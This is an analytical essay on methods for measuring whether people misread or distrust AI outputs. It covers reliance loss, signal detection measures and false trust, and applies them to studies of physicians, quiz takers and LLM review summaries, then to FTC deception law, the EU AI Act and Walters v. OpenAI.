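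Suppose Gita and Hugo each state the chance of freezing every night, and salt if their own figure is above 9%. Gita always states half the true chance. Her highest figure is 7.9%, so she never salts, and she scores −7.96. Hugo says 8% every night, so he never salts either and gets the same score. But Gita gives a different figure for each of the four kinds of night. Anyone who knew her habit could double her figures and score −5.69, so her belief loss is zero and her optimisation loss is 100%. Hugo's figure is the same every night, so nobody could use it to tell the nights apart, and his belief loss is 100%.

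Wu and colleagues describe this as separating failure to extract information from failure to use it. These are not the same as comprehension failure and discounting. Gita may have misread every forecast in the same way, which is a comprehension failure even though her belief loss is zero, or she may have read them all correctly and decided that forecasters exaggerate. Hugo may not have understood any forecast, or he may have understood them all and trusted none.

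To tell comprehension failure from informed discounting, the experimenter also has to ask participants what the forecast was, and score these attributed claims as if each participant had acted on them. If Gita reports the forecast as 7.9% when it was 15.87%, her attributed claims score −7.96, so the whole 2.27-point loss came from misreading. If she reports the forecasts correctly, her attributed claims score −5.69, and she lost the 2.27 points after reading them. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) divides losses more finely, into those from starting with the wrong expectations, not taking in the signal properly, updating beliefs incorrectly, and choosing badly given those beliefs. An experimenter can look for these four losses in the participant's first answer, attributed claim, own belief and decision, respectively.

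If participants only chose whether to salt, Gita and Hugo would give identical answers, and the analysis would attribute both losses to belief. Wu and colleagues warn about this problem and recommend asking participants for their beliefs directly.

But a poorly chosen question about beliefs can make participants seem to have understood less than they did. In a 2021 experiment by Kale and colleagues, participants looked at charts of a fantasy sports team's predicted scores, with and without a new player, and decided whether to pay for him. They also estimated the chance that a score with him would beat a score without him. Taken at face value, these estimates implied much worse decisions than the ones participants made. After Wu and colleagues calibrated them, the estimates captured a large share of the charts' value. So participants had learned a good deal from the charts but had trouble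 expressing it as the chance they were asked to estimate. That chance was harder to read off the charts than the team's chance of winning, which the decision depended on. An experimenter who used the estimates as a comprehension test would have reported a failure, even though participants' decisions were close to the best that their information allowed.

### Following an AI too often, or in the wrong cases

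When the output is a recommendation, people can follow it or keep their own answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) gives the usual terms for the two possible errors, over-reliance for accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance for rejecting correct advice. Both terms classify a decision by whether the advice was correct. If a chatbot is right about colds 90% of the time, following it on every cold is sensible, but the user will count as over-reliant one time in ten.

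Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, judge decisions by what a person could have known when she made them. They define a user's *reliance level* as the share of cases in which she takes the AI's answer, counting only those in which it differs from her own first answer. They then calculate three scores to compare with her actual score:

- The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or never following it.
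- The benchmark is the score of an ideal user who picks the better answer in each case, as far as the available information allows.
- The constrained benchmark is the best score that an ideal user could reach while following the AI exactly as often as the participant did.

*Reliance loss*, the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark, measures what the participant lost by following the AI too often or too rarely. *Discrimination loss*, the gap between the constrained benchmark and her actual score, measures what she lost by following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark.

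Suppose a chatbot and its users disagree about 100 yes-or-no questions, 60 about colds and 40 about rashes. The chatbot is right on 54 of the cold questions and 12 of the rash questions, and the users are right on the rest. A user who always follows the chatbot gets 66 right. A user who follows it on colds and ignores it on rashes gets 54 + 28 = 82 right, which is 16 more. Ines and Jack both follow it on 50 of the cold questions. Ines also follows it on 10 of the rash questions, while Jack follows it on none. Neither can tell which of its answers within a topic are right.

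| | Right answers | Best possible at the same reliance level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 70 | 82 | 0% | 12 / 16 = 75% |
| Jack | 74 | 74 | 8 / 16 = 50% | 0% |

Ines follows the chatbot 60 times, as often as an ideal user would, so an experimenter who looked only at her acceptance rate would find nothing wrong. Jack knows when to follow the chatbot but should follow it more often.

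The analysis requires each participant's first answer, the AI's answer, the final answer, the correct answer and the payoffs. The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different, as with written reviews. If the experimenter treats her data as the full distribution of cases, the ideal user in effect knows the answer to each case in advance, and the discrimination loss is overestimated. If she groups similar cases, the ideal user knows too little. Guo and colleagues used the first approach for their main results and checked their conclusions with the second.

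Guo and colleagues applied the method to three earlier experiments. In one, people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues, who ran that experiment, suspected that explanations hadn't helped because they made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than they should have, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the shortfall was discrimination loss. Lowering people's trust in the AI would therefore have improved their performance by almost nothing, but helping them see which answers were doubtful could have improved it a lot.

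In Lai and Tan's experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that copying it beat their own performance in almost every condition. Combining the two could add hardly anything. Participants who saw the AI's overall accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw highlighted words, though their reliance losses were similar. The smaller discrimination loss is odd because one accuracy figure for all reviews can't show which ones the AI got wrong. Guo and colleagues suggest that participants learned something from the figure about how the AI's answers relate to the truth. The figure may also have led them to overrule the AI only when they felt sure of themselves.

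The third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it from the start, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. So the usual procedure for measuring weight of advice, in which people answer first, may change how they use the advice.

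### Why discrimination loss needs a comprehension score beside it

Suppose that whenever the chatbot answers a question about a rash, it adds that it can't judge rashes well from a description. Ines follows its answers on 10 rashes anyway, and her discrimination loss is 75% whatever her reason. She may have skipped the warning or taken it as a routine disclaimer. She may have understood it but thought she was even worse at judging rashes than the chatbot. Or she may know so little about skin that she didn't recognise the question as one about a rash.

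Guo and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They note that discrimination loss can come from misjudging how likely either the AI or the person is to be right, and that their method doesn't separate these two causes. Misreading the AI's output is another cause, and it can lead even someone who knows the subject well to misjudge how likely the AI is to be right.

Reliance loss has the same problem as the uncorrected weight of advice. The reliance level compares the final answer with what the AI actually said, so a misreading can look like a rejection of the advice.

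After each case, the experimenter can ask participants what the chatbot said and how sure it sounded, then compare the cases they understood with those they misread. This comparison is only suggestive, because participants may misread the cases they find difficult for other reasons. If a randomly assigned restatement reduces discrimination loss, that is stronger evidence of comprehension failure, provided that the restatement didn't also change participants' beliefs about the chatbot's reliability.

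### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory offers a simpler way to separate good judgement from general willingness to accept. It needs only two rates. The hit rate H is the share of correct advice that people follow, and the false alarm rate F is the share of incorrect advice that they follow. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts both only where the person and the AI disagreed at first, since someone who already agrees has nothing to accept. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

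d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F)).

The function z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The *sensitivity* d′ is zero if people follow correct and incorrect advice equally often, and it rises as they get better at telling the two apart. The *criterion* c is positive if people tend not to follow advice, whether correct or incorrect, and negative if they tend to follow it.

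In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from guidelines and textbooks. They tested it with 46 physicians, using Llama-4 Scout as the language model. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer and citations, rated whether each cited passage supported the answer, and kept or changed their own answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers.

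The effect depended heavily on those ratings. When physicians had been wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if they thought no citation supported it, and 77% of the time if they thought at least one did. When they had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time when they saw no supporting citation and 35% of the time when they saw one, so the false alarm rates were 8% and 65%.

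| Physician's rating | Followed correct advice (H) | Followed incorrect advice (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one citation supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 15 of 23 (65.2%) | 0.34 | −0.56 |
| No citation supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 2 of 25 (8.0%) | 0.99 | 0.91 |

For the upper row, z(0.769) is 0.73 and z(0.652) is 0.39. Their difference is 0.34, and half their sum, with the sign reversed, is −0.56.

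The main difference is in the criterion. Physicians who saw support were much more willing to switch, whether CORA was right or wrong. A rough calculation that treats each physician's decisions as independent puts the difference between the two criteria at 1.47 (95% confidence interval about 1.0 to 2.0). Sensitivity was 0.65 lower with support, but the interval for that difference is about −0.3 to 1.6. The 48 cases of incorrect advice are too few to tell whether physicians who saw support were worse at distinguishing good advice from bad.

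Chanda and colleagues' results don't show that citations caused the switching, because supporting citations weren't assigned at random. The physicians rated the passages themselves after seeing CORA's answer, and those who found the answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it. The researchers told them to judge the passages separately from the answer, but nobody can check whether they did. As Chanda and colleagues say, testing for a causal effect would require an experiment that varies the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citations independently.

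H also covers questions that the physician had got wrong before seeing the output, and F covers those she had got right, whereas in a standard signal detection experiment the observer faces both kinds of trial from the same starting point. People usually feel surer of answers they know, so physicians would probably give up their wrong answers more easily even if they never examined the advice. Part of the sensitivity in the table may therefore reflect what they already knew about skin disease.

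An analysis of disagreements between physicians and CORA leaves out some cases. After physicians saw CORA's advice, 23 correct answers became incorrect, but the table includes only 17 of these changes. If the published counts are right, in the other six cases the physician abandoned a correct answer that CORA had also given. The physicians may have misread CORA's answer, which would make these cases the clearest candidates for comprehension failure in the study.

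### Whether the criterion was wrong

Whether a criterion of −0.56 shows gullibility depends on how often the advice is right. CORA was right in 171 of the 219 cases in the table, so a physician who always took its answer would have been right 171 times. The actual physicians ended up right in 141. Even where they saw no support, always following CORA would have given 50 right answers out of 75 instead of 40. So if all errors are equally harmful, the physicians changed their minds too rarely on average, despite the alarming figure of 15 out of 23. But they couldn't have known these proportions, and a wrong change of mind may harm a patient more than a missed correction.

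The physicians also had good reason to take account of the citations. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question saw support, and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. Someone who knew those figures would be more willing to accept supported answers, as the physicians were. A shift in criterion can therefore be part of informed discounting.

None of this measures whether physicians understood CORA's answer, which was one option from a list and hard to misunderstand. But Chanda and colleagues argue that a passage CORA cites can concern the right disease without establishing the answer, and that physicians didn't reliably notice the difference. That would be a comprehension failure, with "this passage doesn't settle the question" as the reference reading. However, the researchers had no independent reading of the passages to compare with the physicians' ratings.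 They reason that no source could truly support a wrong answer, but an outdated guideline can, and a physician who rated it as supportive would have read it correctly. A panel of specialists who judged each passage without knowing which answer was right could have settled whether the physicians misread the passages.

### When incorrect advice is rare

Small counts can also produce a rate of exactly zero. If physicians had resisted the incorrect advice in all 25 decisions in the lower row, F would have been zero and z(F) minus infinity. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, avoid this by adding 0.5 to each count, which here would give F = 0.5 / 26, or 1.9%. They also use a Bayesian model, so the final estimate reflects the greater uncertainty about the rarer kind of advice.

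The study's 131 participants sorted images into two categories, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI, which was right about 90% of the time in most rounds. Here d′ measures how well people told the images apart, not how well they judged the advice. Correct advice raised d′ by about 1.5 and incorrect advice lowered it by about 0.7. Participants who had read an instruction to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI gained 0.13 less from correct advice than the others. They also lost 0.07 less from incorrect advice, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The instruction apparently made people somewhat warier of all advice without helping them recognise bad advice.

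### Why "false trust" depends on how often the AI errs

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, use a single figure instead. *False trust* is the share of the answers a user judges correct that are in fact wrong. If the AI is right in a share r of cases, then

false trust = F(1 − r) / (F(1 − r) + H·r).

In one experiment, high school graduates judged an AI's answers to very hard problems in maths, physics and chemistry. They couldn't solve most of the problems themselves, and the AI was right on exactly half. Participants who saw its reasoning text accepted 75% of the correct answers and 54% of the incorrect ones. With r = 0.5, false trust is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.75), or 42%. At the same acceptance rates, false trust would be 7% if the AI were right 90% of the time and 74% if it were right 20% of the time, even though the participants'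 judgement would be no different.

Palod and colleagues set the AI's accuracy at 50% because false trust is rare when an AI is almost always right. That is a sensible reason, but it means readers can't compare the study's percentages with those for an AI with a different accuracy, or treat them as estimates for everyday use. Readers can compare groups within the study, since every group saw an AI with the same accuracy.

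Even then, false trust can fall without any improvement in judgement. A user with a sensitivity of 1 and a criterion of 0 accepts 69% of correct answers and 31% of incorrect ones, so with r = 0.5 her false trust is 31%. If she becomes more reluctant to accept answers and her criterion rises to 1, she accepts 31% of correct answers and 7% of incorrect ones. Her false trust drops to 18%, although her sensitivity is still 1 and she now rejects most correct answers.

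Calculating d′ and c from the published rates changes the picture that the paper gives.

| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted if correct | Accepted if incorrect | False trust | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
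| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, sensitivity was about as high with reasoning text as with arguments for and against. This weakens their conclusion that only those arguments improved people's ability to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and that reasoning text merely persuaded them. The two groups differed more clearly in criterion, because people who saw reasoning text were readier to accept answers in general. False trust was also lower with every kind of explanation than with none. Each group had only about 25 people, who judged eight answers each, so even the largest gain in sensitivity over the group without explanations could be due to chance.

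Participants reported only whether they believed each answer was correct. Someone who accepted a wrong answer may have followed the reasoning text closely and missed a subtle mistake, or may have given up after two lines and trusted the AI. Levy and colleagues found that people misjudge how one sentence of reasoning text influences another, but this doesn't help to choose between the two explanations because it concerns a different kind of understanding.

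### What each analysis can attribute to comprehension

These analyses include the attributed claim only if the experimenter adds it. They can locate a problem more precisely than the acceptance rate can, but they also start from what people decided or believed, so they can't show that misreading caused it. The table applies when the experimenter has also asked participants what the output said and randomly assigned some of them to see a plain restatement.

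| Analysis | What it can attribute to comprehension | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Rational benchmark | The points lost in reading, if she scores the attributed claims as well as the decisions | Belief loss by itself, since someone who understands every output and ignores them all has it too. Consistent misreading can also appear as optimisation loss |
| Reliance loss and discrimination loss | A fall in discrimination loss when a restatement improves comprehension and leaves reliability beliefs unchanged | Discrimination loss by itself, which also includes poor knowledge of the subject and misjudgement of one's own ability |
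| Signal detection | A rise in d′ under the same conditions | A low d′ or a shift in c by itself, since both can occur among people who understood every output |
| False trust | Nothing by itself. A fall after a restatement needs checking against H and F | A difference between studies, which may only reflect how often each AI was wrong |

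## What the results allow one to conclude about harm

An output harms someone by misleading them only if it gives them a false belief or makes an existing belief less accurate, that belief changes a decision, and the decision leaves them worse off than they would have been without the output.

Suppose Clara asks a chatbot whether she can take two medicines together, and it wrongly says yes. If she already thought so, the answer hasn't changed her belief. If she believes the chatbot but never needs the second medicine, the answer hasn't changed what she does. If she takes both and nothing happens, she has run a risk but is no worse off.

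An experimenter usually can't tell whether the output harmed Clara in particular, because nobody can observe what she would have done without it. Groups are easier. If 12 of 1,000 people who saw the output have a bad reaction, compared with 4 of 1,000 similar people who didn't, the best estimate is that it caused eight reactions. (Outputs can also do harm without misleading anyone, for example by revealing a secret, but that needs different evidence.)

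### What each measurement supports

| Measurement | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What participants think the AI said, compared with the reference reading | An explanation of why they hold a false belief | Whether they believed what they read |
| What they believe, compared with the truth and with the beliefs of people who saw no output | A belief made falser | Whether they acted on it |
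| What they decide, compared with people who saw no output | A changed decision | Whether a false belief changed it, and whether it turned out worse |
| How things turn out, compared with people who saw no output | A worse result | Whether a false belief was the cause |

An acceptance rate without a no-output group supports none of the three conditions.

Finding that people who saw an output had less accurate beliefs and made different decisions doesn't show that the beliefs changed the decisions. A prominent button, for example, might have changed them instead. To check, the experimenter can tell a random half of participants the truth after they read the output but before they decide. Suppose 40% of the uncorrected participants take both medicines, compared with 10% of people who never saw the output. If the correction brings the rate down to 10%, the false belief probably explains the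 whole difference. If the rate stays at 40% even though people accept the correction, something else explains it. The correction may make people warier of the chatbot in general, so it's worth testing for this by including a decision about something the correction doesn't mention.

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) included the comparison needed to support a claim of harm, though only quiz answers were at stake. Its 917 participants each answered nine questions on topics such as the 2025 Louvre robbery. Everyone could watch videos that contained the answers, and some could also ask an AI assistant. For one group, the assistant worked normally for two rounds, then gave plausible false answers in the third.

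Among people who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video, the assistant's false answers reduced accuracy to about 20%, 29 to 32 percentage points lower than with no assistant. Among those who had watched it, accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower. Participants' confidence averaged about 4.5 out of 5 whether or not they had an assistant, which suggests that many believed their wrong answers and weren't just copying them to finish the task.

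The split between people who watched and people who didn't is less reliable than it looks, because participants chose whether to watch, and having an assistant may have affected who did. The comparison may therefore be between different kinds of people. But Møller and colleagues also compared everyone they had randomly assigned, and the false answers lowered accuracy in that comparison too.

The experiment also shows why "without the output" and "without the system" are different comparisons. When the assistant worked normally, it raised accuracy by 27 to 35 points among people who hadn't watched. A correct answer therefore helped them about as much as a false one hurt them. An assistant that was right more than about half the time would leave them better off on average than having no assistant, even though each false answer harmed them compared with not seeing it.

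### One acceptance rate, two forecasts

Suppose the chatbot wrongly tells 1,000 people that the two medicines are safe together, and 300 take them because of it. This 30% acceptance rate is consistent with almost any mixture of comprehension failure and discounting among the other 700, as the earlier formula shows.

If those 700 didn't understand the answer, and everyone who understood it believed it, their confusion kept them from being misled. Rewriting the answer in plain words could then raise the number misled from 300 to 1,000. If all 1,000 understood the answer and 700 discounted it, the rewrite wouldn't change the number misled, but that number will grow if people come to trust chatbots more. The table assumes that growing trust doubles the acceptance rate among people who understand, unless it is already 100%.

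| Why 700 people don't follow the false answer | Misled now | After clearer wording | After trust grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| They didn't understand it | 300 | 1,000 | 300 |
| They understood it and discounted it | 300 | 300 | 600 |

The remedies differ as well. If people misunderstand the answer, the developer needs to correct it before making it clearer. If they discount it, the danger is advertising that overstates the chatbot's reliability, and publishing its error rate would help people stay sceptical. A researcher who knows only the 30% figure can't recommend either remedy. They also can't say whether the harm is likely to grow, because users who ignore the answer now may not keep ignoring it.

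A developer usually can't make only the true answers clearer. Suppose the chatbot is right 90% of the time, people follow 30% of its answers because they don't understand the rest, and clearer wording raises this to 100%. For every 1,000 answers, people then follow 630 more true ones and 70 more false ones. The rewrite does more good than harm unless following a false answer does more than nine times as much harm as following a true one does good. The harm probably isn't that large for advice about colds, but it might be for advice about dangerous combinations of medicines.

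### When the output is true

Users lose something when they misread a true output or discount it too much, but the losses differ. Suppose two medicines are dangerous together and a chatbot correctly says "do not take these together". Someone who understands this but distrusts the chatbot too much takes them as she had planned. She has lost the benefit of good advice, but she's no worse off than if she had never asked. Someone else, who had planned to avoid the combination, misses the word "not" and takes both, so the output has misled her and left her worse off than if she hadn't asked.

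So misreading a true output can meet all three conditions for harm, but excessive discounting normally can't, because a person who rejects a claim keeps roughly the belief she had before. The exception is someone who distrusts the chatbot so much that she does the opposite of what it says. If a study pools the two errors, we can't tell from its results how much of the loss is harm and how much is missed benefit. Both errors can lead to the same injury and may be worth preventing.

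Informed discounting of an unreliable chatbot can be reasonable even when it leads a user to ignore a correct warning. In that case the chatbot needs to improve, and persuading the user to trust it more would be a mistake.

### Effects that cancel out

The average effect can be near zero even when the output has misled one group and made another overcautious. Suppose 1,000 people read that their symptom is "probably not serious", and for 750 of them it isn't serious. Half take "probably" to mean "almost certainly", as Ana did. The other half understand it but distrust the chatbot so much that its reassurance worries them. Without the output, half of each group would see a doctor. The table assumes that within each group, people with serious conditions are as likely to see a doctor as everyone else.

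| | Serious cases | See a doctor without the output | See a doctor with it | Serious cases missed without it | Serious cases missed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 who misread it | 200 | 50% | 20% | 100 | 160 |
| 500 who distrust it | 50 | 50% | 80% | 25 | 10 |
| Everyone | 250 | 50% | 50% | 125 | 170 |

The overall share of people who see a doctor doesn't change, so an experimenter who looks only at that share will report no effect. But 45 more people with serious conditions go without a doctor, because the people who misread the output are the most likely to be ill. If both groups had the same number of serious cases, the total number of missed cases would stay at 125, but the output would still have harmed some people and helped others.

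Average beliefs can hide the same thing. If everyone starts at 70%, and the output moves half of them to 95% and half to 45%, the average belief is still 70%. But if the true figure is 75%, the average error has grown from 5 percentage points to 25. Experimenters should therefore report the average size of people's errors as well as their average belief.

She can also compare groups she defined before anyone saw the output, for example by age or trust in chatbots. Sorting people afterwards by how they read the output is riskier, for the same reason that it is risky to drop people who fail a comprehension test.

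### AI summaries of product reviews

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of California, San Diego, measured how often LLMs change the tone of a text when they summarise it, and whether this affects what people say they would buy.

UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios or a model's summaries of them. The researchers chose cases in which the model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for readers of the originals. In their published replies to peer reviewers, Alessa and colleagues add that people were willing to pay 4.5% more after reading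 a summary.

The paper's abstract describes people as "32% more likely" to buy, but 32 is the difference in percentage points between 52% and 84%. The relative increase is about 60%.

The result is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers report a chi-squared statistic of 78, which with two equal groups implies about 690 purchase decisions, or ten per person. If each person's ten answers counted as only 2.7 independent ones, as in the earlier example, the statistic would fall to about 21, which would still very rarely occur by chance.

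The study provides weaker evidence on the three conditions for harm. The summaries misrepresented the reviewers' tone, so anyone who took a summary as a faithful report was probably misled about what the reviewer thought. But purchase intentions don't show what readers thought the summary said, or whether they believed it. Readers might also have preferred the summaries because they were shorter and left out tedious detail. A third group given summaries of the same length that kept the original tone would have separated the effect of tone from the effect of summarising.

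A changed intention is also not the same as a changed decision. Participants said they would buy the product in 52% of cases even after reading a neutral or negative review, so saying yes may have meant little when no money was involved. The price result is more modest, at 4.5%, or $1.80 on a $40 headset.

These results don't show that anyone ended up worse off. The original review is a sensible comparison for measuring distortion, but it may not describe the product accurately. If an angry customer happened to receive a faulty headset, a summary that softens the review could lead the next customer to a good purchase. To show harm, researchers would need to follow people who bought the products and find out whether those who read the summaries were less satisfied or returned more products.

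### How often summaries mislead in that direction

According to the published abstract, LLMs changed the tone in 26.42% of cases, but that average includes summaries of news interviews. For product reviews alone, the figures that Alessa and colleagues give for their six models average about 22%.

Most of those changes weren't the kind that participants saw. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, breaks the changes down for four of the models. The table gives percentages of all product summaries.

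| Model | Neutral or negative became positive | Any more favourable shift | Any less favourable shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 4.0% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.7% | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.9% | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8% | 10.7% | 23.8% |

Only about 4% of summaries made the kind of change that the experiment tested. If each of those raises purchase intentions by 32 points, the average increase over all summaries is a little over one point. Shifts in the other direction were about as common for three of the models, and more than twice as common for Phi-3-mini. If those shifts lower purchase intentions by a similar amount, the average effect could be close to zero or negative. Even then, some shoppers would be buying things they should have avoided while others passed over good ones.

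Even these percentages may be too high. The tone of each text was classified by a model, GPT-4o-mini, which was right 92% of the time when the researchers tested it against 500 reviewers' star ratings. If its mistakes on a review and on the summary of that review were independent, up to 15% of pairs would seem to change in tone without any real change, and three of the four models had total rates of only 14.5% to 16%. The true share of false alarms should be lower than 15%, because the mistakes probably aren't independent. A review that is hard to classify tends to have a summary that is too.

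One peer reviewer objected that the researchers never compared LLMs with human summarisers, who also change the tone of what they summarise. Alessa and colleagues replied that nobody could hire enough people to summarise reviews on this scale, so the relevant question is whether the models' distortions are acceptable. That is a reasonable question for a shop deciding whether to use the summaries. But to support a claim of harm, researchers should compare the summaries with what shoppers would read instead, which may be the full review, a star rating or nothing.

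News coverage has also mixed up the study's findings. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that the AI hallucinated 60% of the time when asked about the products. That figure comes from a separate test in which models judged whether news events had happened, so it doesn't show how often product summaries are wrong.

### What three legal tests require

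Some laws against misleading people don't require proof of harm. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. In a policy statement to Congress, it defined deception as a claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do (FTC, 1983).

The FTC treats injury and materiality as the same thing, because a consumer who would have chosen differently without the claim has already been injured. It does not require proof that the claim actually deceived anyone, or a separate test of whether buyers ended up worse off. It also takes preferences as given, so it does not need to ask whether the product the consumer would have chosen was objectively better.

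The FTC's policy covers practices that mislead a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers, though it gives no percentage. If 30% of consumers believe a false and material claim, and their reading is reasonable, the FTC may have a case without knowing whether the other 70% misunderstood the claim or distrusted it. The pooled figure may therefore be enough to establish deception, even though it can't support a forecast of harm.

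Comprehension and discounting still matter to how the FTC judges a claim. The FTC accepts surveys as evidence of what consumers take a claim to mean, and a comprehension test can supply that evidence. A company isn't liable for every odd misreading, and the FTC gives the example of the few people who might think that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The FTC also generally leaves alone obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, which in effect exempts claims that everyone discounts. But it warns that fine print and routine disclaimers may not cure a misleading claim.

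Under this test, the product-summary study looks stronger. If a shop's summary turns a negative review into a positive one, a 32-point rise in purchase intentions is good evidence that the change is material, even though the study doesn't show that any buyer was worse off.

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act requires much more. It bans AI systems that use subliminal or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause them to take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

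An investigator would want a comparison group that saw no output to show that the output changed people's decisions. To show that it impaired their ability to make an informed decision, she could test whether they understood it and knew how reliable the system was. Someone who understands an output and rejects it on good grounds has made an informed decision. An ordinary error about two medicines would probably fall outside the ban on manipulative or deceptive techniques, however much harm it did, because the system used no such technique. Misleading someone into buying a slightly overpriced headset would probably fall outside it too, because the harm is too small.

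*Walters v. OpenAI* was a defamation case, and in defamation the person harmed is the one the statement describes. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun rights organisation. ChatGPT falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling from the organisation. Riehl found within about an hour and a half that this was false, and never published it. Walters sued, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

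The court, as quoted in Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as stating "actual facts" without trying to verify it. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT produced "flat-out fictional responses", and he had seen repeated disclaimers. According to a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, he had also received warnings that ChatGPT couldn't open the link he gave it and had no information about the period in question. The court found separately that Walters had not shown OpenAI was at fault, and Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages.

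Riehl's response is a very clear case of informed discounting. He understood the accusation, had good reason to doubt its source, and checked it. The output gave him no lasting false belief, didn't change what he published and, by Walters's own account, did no damage. The court described part of this in terms of what a reader could have "understood", but Riehl understood the sentence about Walters and didn't believe it.

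Riehl's case is weak evidence about other readers. A court that relies on what "a reasonable user like Riehl" would believe is making an assumption that researchers could test. They could show ordinary users the same answer and warnings, then ask what ChatGPT said and what they think is true. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, argues that this assumption may become harder to sustain as people come to trust AI more. This implies that people may come to believe false outputs they now discount. She adds that Walters might have failed for a different reason in England, where a claimant has to show serious harm to reputation, which is difficult when the only reader didn't believe the statement.

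### Whether users' distrust excuses the developer

Many people will feel that a developer shouldn't escape responsibility just because its users have learned not to believe its product. Walters's lawyers made a similar argument in a brief reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. They compared OpenAI to a gossip who begins each wild accusation with "Now this may not be true, but…" and said the responsible course was not to spread false rumours at all.

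Counting only the people misled can also seem to reward a less accurate chatbot. Suppose users believe everything a chatbot tells them when it is right 95% of the time, and nothing when it is right half the time. The less accurate chatbot scores better because its false answers fool no one. But its users gain nothing from it, and they waste their time if they check every answer. In practice, some people will also start using it before they have learned to distrust it, and its false answers may mislead them.

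Wrongdoing and harm are separate findings. An experiment that finds no one was misled is evidence that the output did no harm of this kind to people like the participants. It doesn't show that releasing the system was acceptable, which depends on how often the developer knew it would be wrong, what precautions were available, and what the developer told users. Under the FTC's test, a company can break the law by making a claim that is likely to mislead, even if no one has believed it yet. Harm can also occur without wrongdoing, as when a user misreads an accurate and carefully worded answer and stays at home with a serious illness.

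The separation isn't complete in defamation law. In *Walters*, the reader's disbelief counted against both the wrong itself and any damage, because it helped to show that the statement had no defamatory meaning. The court considered OpenAI's conduct separately, but it refused to treat releasing a chatbot known to make mistakes as negligence in itself. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently, and an experiment on readers could not have supplied it.
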